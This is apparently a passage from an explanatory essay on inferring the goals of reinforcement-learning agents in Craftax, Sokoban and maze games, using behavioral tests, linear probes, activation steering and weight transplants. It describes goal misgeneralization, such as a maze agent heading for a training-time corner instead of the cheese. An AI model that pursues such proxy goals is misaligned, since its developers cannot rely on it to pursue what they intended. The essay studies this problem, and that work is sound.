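A method that works on agents given instructions may still fail on ordinary agents trained on the achievement reward. An instructed agent is told what to do at every step, while an ordinary agent's goal exists only in its weights. Copies of an ordinary agent, each fine-tuned on a single reward, would be a closer match. Ordinary agents may also have less clear-cut goals because they were trained on 22 rewards at once.

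### Agents with a mixture of goals

An agent may not have a single goal to infer. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where they could specify some goals directly and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, as if those features were hidden instructions.

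The invented cow data fit a mixture exactly. Suppose that in each trial an agent acts on goal A with probability 0.04, on B with 0.55, on C with 0.31, and on none of them with 0.10. The predicted hunting rates are:

- Food low, no earlier meal: 0.04 + 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.90
- Food low, earlier meal: 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.86
- Food full, no earlier meal: 0.04 + 0.31 = 0.35
- Food full, earlier meal: 0.31

The perfect fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model has three free numbers for four hunting rates. It would fit any results in which the effects of food and the earlier meal add up and no probability comes out negative. The fit also doesn't show what "acting on C with probability 0.31" means. About three in ten agents might attack every cow. Each agent might instead attack cows only in certain situations, such as in daylight or when facing the cow at the start, or might choose at random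 every time.

The experimenter can distinguish these explanations with the recordings and some extra runs. Each agent's hunting rate in the recordings will show whether a few agents attack every cow. To separate hidden triggers from random choice, the experimenter can run one agent 20 times from each of 100 different starting states with full food, using different random numbers each time. If the agent chooses at random, it should hunt in roughly a third of the runs from every state, and the standard deviation of that share across states should be about 0.11. If features of the state decide, the agent should hunt in nearly all the runs from some states and hardly any from others, and the standard deviation should be close to 0.47.

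If features of the state determine whether the agent hunts, the next step is to find out which ones. The experimenter can compare states where the agent hunts with states where it does not, pick a likely feature, and change only that feature in a new set of matched worlds. The new worlds are essential because, with 100 states and dozens of features, some feature will correlate with hunting by chance.

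The order of training can also create mixtures. Agents that Brown and Young trained on one object and then on another still valued features of the first object, even when the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned to value the second object's other feature much less. Crafter agents also learn in sequence, though the reward doesn't change, because they master wood and tables long before iron. Brown and Young didn't test this case, but an experimenter can do so by running the competing-target tests on copies of the agent saved at different points in training. If a preference for wood appears early and survives after the agent has learned to make iron tools, the final agent may still value wood for its own sake.

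## Checking the inference against the network's internals

An experimenter who has inferred a goal from an agent's behavior can also look for it inside the network. If the agent hunts cows to keep its food up, some part of the network should respond to hunger, and altering that part should change the hunting. Finding both effects would support the inference, while a mismatch would suggest that the list of candidate goals is missing one.

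The most direct attempt to check an inferred goal against a network's internals in Craftax is *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), a forum post about preliminary research. Its author trained one agent in full Craftax with PPO for 1 billion steps. The network, a transformer with about 5 million weights, reads a buffer of past observations in numerical form, so the agent has memory. The author wanted to know whether the network stores the agent's current goal, and whether changing that stored goal would make the agent pursue something else.

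### Probing for the next goal

While a network processes an observation, its internal units take on values called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from them. For each possible answer k, it computes a weighted sum of the activations g and picks the answer with the highest score:

score of k = wₖ · g

Training the probe changes only the probe's weights wₖ, not the network's. The author trained probes to predict the next achievement the agent would unlock, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square in view it would interact with. These probes were highly accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation, with no access to the network, were just as accurate.

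A further experiment tried steering, which uses the probe's weights to change the agent's activations. Adding the vector for iron, for example, pushes the activations toward the pattern that the probe associates with iron. Steering did not make the agent pursue other goals.

### Why the raw observation is the right comparison

A network computes its activations from its observations, so a probe on the activations may recover facts that were already in the input. Such facts describe the game, not the agent's goal. The probe's accuracy is evidence that the network has computed something more only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on the raw observations.

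In Craftax, an inferred goal is hard to check against the network's internals because the next step is often obvious from the inventory. A player who is beside a table and has wood, stone and a wood pickaxe will probably make a stone pickaxe. A linear probe can predict this from a few inventory numbers, whatever the agent's goal. Agents with different goals also share many steps in the achievement tree, so even a perfect prediction of the next item would often not tell them apart.

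Because the two probes tie, their accuracy is not evidence that the network stores a goal, though it may still store one. The network might represent "get iron next" exactly when the inventory already points to iron, in which case both probes would do equally well. The post concludes that the activations contain no additional information about goals, but a comparison of linear probes on four targets can't establish that.

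Overall accuracy can also hide a difference. Suppose the observation settles the next item in 90% of situations, and that a probe on the observation guesses correctly in half of the rest. Its accuracy is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

A probe that read a stored goal in 70% of the unclear situations would score 97% overall, only two points more than a probe that guessed in those situations, and the gap would be easy to dismiss. If the experimenter tested only unclear situations, such as the choice between an iron pickaxe and an iron sword when there is material for only one, the same probes would score 70% and 50%. Probes therefore need worlds that distinguish between possible goals, as behavioral tests do.

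It also helps to test the probes on agents with known goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* reports that its Craftax-Classic agents succeed 98% of the time when asked for nine pieces of wood, and equally often for nine saplings. The experimenter could give such an agent the same scene with each request and leave the request out of the raw-observation probe's data. If a probe on the activations can't recover the request here, its failure to find a goal in an ordinary agent is only weak evidence that the activations don't encode one.

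### Agents that plan in Sokoban

The same comparison gave a different result in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game without being given a model of its rules. Its layers keep the layout of the board, with 32 activations for each square.

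For every square, linear probes on the Sokoban agent's network predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. These probes did much better than probes on the raw observation. The observation shows where the boxes and targets are, but working out the route takes computation that a linear probe can't do, so the network must have done it.

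Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent took by default, and a long one. At each step they added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials aimed at changing its own path and 80.6% of those aimed at changing a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

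In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also tried probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. These are more like the Craftax probes. In the table, the prediction score (F1) combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The steering columns show how often editing the activations changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked.

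| Probe | Prediction score | Steering success, average | Steering success, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe but barely steered the agent. An experimenter who had tried only the last two probes might have concluded that the network had no plan to edit. The Craftax agent might similarly organize its behavior around something other than the next item or achievement.

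Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found the plan without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they identified 59 channels (grids of activations, one value per square) that store future moves. Clearing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in networks from four other training seeds.

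Researchers disagree about whether this is search. Bush and colleagues describe a search from both ends that evaluates and revises plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that the network compares the values of several plans before choosing one, although they have low confidence in that conclusion.

However, a plan is different from a goal. These Sokoban agents always have the same task, so the experiments show how an agent gets boxes to targets but not how it acquires that goal. A readable plan would still be useful in Crafter, because if it continued past the iron to a furnace and then to a diamond, the iron would be an instrumental subgoal.

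There are reasons to expect less planning in Craftax than in Sokoban. A Craftax player sees a small part of the map and can collect many rewards by responding to what is in view, while a Sokoban player sees the whole board and has to think ahead to avoid irreversible mistakes. The networks also differ, so the comparison can't show whether the game or the architecture explains the different results.

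### When steering fails

The failed steering is more evidence against a simple goal representation in the Craftax agent, but the edit may be at fault. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of editing world models, networks that predict what a game will show next. They tested three world models in Crafter and two other environments. Ten of their methods learned or calculated a correction from examples, and some derived it from a linear probe. As a reference, they replaced the model's activations with those it produced when given the real observation.

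In Crafter, the reference edit raised the accuracy of the predicted tiles by 15.2, 2.7 and 8.3 percentage points in the three models, while the best of the ten other methods raised it by 0.9, 0.3 and 2.2 points. Editing the activations could therefore correct the predictions much more than those methods did. These were world models, not agents, but the result is a reason to be careful about claiming that a probe vector failed because there was nothing in the activations to steer.

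An experimenter could try the reference method on a Craftax agent by copying activations from a moment when it is heading for iron into a moment when it is heading for wood. The copied activations would also encode the agent's surroundings, so the two moments should have identical observations and differ only in what happened earlier. If the agent turned toward the iron after the copying, the copied activations would contain whatever determined its choice.

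### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected an agent in a maze game by changing a single activation. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find cheese, which during training was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the corner.

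Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after accounting for the length of the path. This suggests that features of the maze partly determine which goal the agent pursues.

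They then found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

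Finally, the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at a location they chose. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. Control was only partial, and the agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

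This shows that the agent's behavior depends on an internal record of where the cheese is. Such a record could be closer to a belief than to a goal. If an agent wants cheese, changing where it believes the cheese is will change where it goes but not what it wants. Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, the agent often acted as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more. One might expect this result if the activations represent whether cheese is present rather than how much the agent wants it.

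An edit that changes the agent's goal should make it choose a different object without changing its information about where the objects are. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* comes closer to this. It describes a maze agent whose activations in certain channels followed almost the same pattern for each of four targets, but at different overall levels. Adding a constant to these activations completely redirected the agent in a maze where it could reach any target directly. A similar test in Craftax would place iron and coal at equal distances from the agent and look for an edit that switches its choice from one to the other. The edit should work wherever the iron and coal are, because an edit that always turns the agent left could pass in a single layout.

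### Moving weights between Craftax agents

After the probes failed, the author of *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* turned from the activations to the weights. A network might have no stored record of its current goal but still have weights that make certain actions more attractive in certain situations. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a copy of the original agent for another 50 million steps on a single new reward, with a heavy penalty on the size of the changes to its weights.
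2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and copy only the most-changed ones back into the original agent.
3. Measure how much of the new reward this agent earns, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

The author used 12 rewards: four for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, four for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. All of these actions can be useful in ordinary play, and the game normally rewards all but the last two the first time they happen.

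Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, let the original agent do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy. The author then compared which weights had changed most.

Rewards that call for similar skills changed many of the same weights. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, for example. There was also significant overlap when the author repeated the training for one reward with five different environment seeds. By chance, almost no weights would be among the top 0.5% in all five runs:

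5,000,000 × 0.005⁵ ≈ 0.00002

The overlap is therefore not due to chance, but it may not depend on the reward. Some weights may change under any further training because they strongly affect the output, and these would show up in all five runs whatever the reward. To check for this, the experimenter would have to compare the overlap between runs with the same reward to the overlap between runs with different rewards. The published figures don't allow a direct comparison, because those for different rewards count weights shared by two runs and those for the same reward count weights shared by all five.

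In the last test, the author copied the weights for two rewards into the original agent at once, averaging any that appeared in both sets. The agent mostly pursued both goals and kept much of its improvement on each.

### Reflexes, hidden goals or new goals

The author concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to specific goals and does not plan far ahead. On this reading, seeing coal triggers a tendency to mine it, and training on coal strengthens that tendency. The agent seems to have no general mechanism that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. The author calls the weight results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal-related information that could be used to control it.

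Reflexes would explain why so few weights are enough and why two sets combine with little interference. They would also explain why the probes did no better than the observation, since a reflex responds to what is in view. But the results fit other explanations too.

The agent might represent goals in a form that linear probes can't detect. A goal could depend on a combination of activations, such as two units being both high or both low, or be spread across many layers. Nonlinear probes could detect such a goal, but they can also learn to compute the goal themselves, so they would need the same comparison with the raw observation. The weight experiment doesn't rule out such a goal, because a few weights could change how strongly it affects the actions.

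The small number of changed weights is also less surprising than it looks. A penalty on the absolute size of changes tends to concentrate them in few weights, so the small number may come partly from the training method. Even a few hundred weights can have a large effect. If the layer before the output has 256 units, for example, the score of each action depends directly on 256 weights and one constant. Crafting a torch is a single action in Craftax, so changing those 257 numbers could make the agent attempt it far more often. The agent would then earn more of the torch reward without having torches as a goal in any deeper sense. Changing the score of one action could not explain hunting, which takes many different actions.

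Edited worlds can distinguish a reflex from a plan, which higher reward can't do. The experimenter could put the torch-making agent beside a table with wood but no coal, and place coal behind a wall it must dig through. A reflex to craft torches when the materials are at hand would not be triggered here. If the agent fetches the coal and returns to the table, it is pursuing torches over many steps, and the evidence for this is stronger if the original agent doesn't do the same in that world.

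The extra training may also have created the goals instead of revealing them. Fifty million steps is only 5% of the original training, but the agent could already survive, fight and gather, so it had little to learn except what to use these skills for. Old preferences can survive further training, as they did in Brown and Young's maze agents, even though their second stage of training was as long as the first. A retrained Craftax agent may therefore have a mixture of old and new goals, which would make it a poor guide to the original.

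Two controls would help. One is to retrain the agent to do something it had no reason to do before, such as standing next to trees. If this changes as few weights as retraining it to gather coal, the small number is no evidence that the agent already had a goal of gathering coal. The other is to weaken the coal weights in the original agent and watch it play normally. If it gathers less coal but otherwise plays as well as before, those weights probably contributed to its coal-gathering.

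All 12 rewards and all five seeds started from the same original agent, so the results may not hold for others. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a collection of instruction-following agents for Minecraft, shows how much such agents can vary. *MultiSTEVE-1s* reports that changing the last bit of one initial weight produced agents whose behavior differed almost as much as with entirely different random choices. Repeating the Craftax study would not be very expensive. Ten original agents and 12 retrained copies of each would take:

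10 × (1 billion + 12 × 50 million) = 16 billion steps

This is about 17 GPU-hours at the best-case speed for Craftax, though a transformer would take longer.

### What a Craftax agent's critic tracks

In a more recent study, Naderi and colleagues trained a Craftax-Classic agent for 10 billion steps, froze it, and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed when they edited part of an observation. Before each test, they wrote down how the estimates should be ordered if the critic had learned the relevant rule.

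| Expected result | Cases tested | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|
| A late-game inventory lowers the estimate, in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 | 89.1% |
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe beats having only one of them or neither | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe beats having only one of them or neither | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
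| Visible water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| A visible cow adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

The critic did much better than random ordering, which would rank a diamond with an iron pickaxe first among the four combinations 25% of the time and a ripe plant above an unripe one 50% of the time. But the diamond, iron and plant tests used moments just before the agent collected the object, so they show that the critic recognizes an immediate opportunity but don't show that it can plan a route to a distant one.

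The inventory result supports the explanation for why probes on raw observations do well in full Craftax. The agents and networks differ, but in both cases the inventory contains a lot of information about how far the player has progressed.

With health at 2, a visible cow raised the critic's estimate of future reward more when food was at 0 than when it was at 9 in 99.8% of cases. This doesn't by itself show that the actor hunts cows to keep its food up. A starving player that eats will live to earn more reward, so a critic that predicts reward well should value cows more when food is low, even if the actor attacks every cow it sees. In CoinRun, the critic and the actor had learned different proxies.

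The experimenter could make the same edits and read the actor's output instead. This agent has no memory, so a single pass through the network gives the probability of every action. In scenes where a cow is directly in front of the player, the experimenter would change the food level from 0 to 9 and compare the probability of attacking. If that probability stays high at both levels, the agent probably attacks cows whether or not it needs food, whatever its critic predicts. If it falls when food is full, the experimenter would next repeat the test in the game itself, with the cow a few cells away, to see if hunger also affects whether the agent pursues it.
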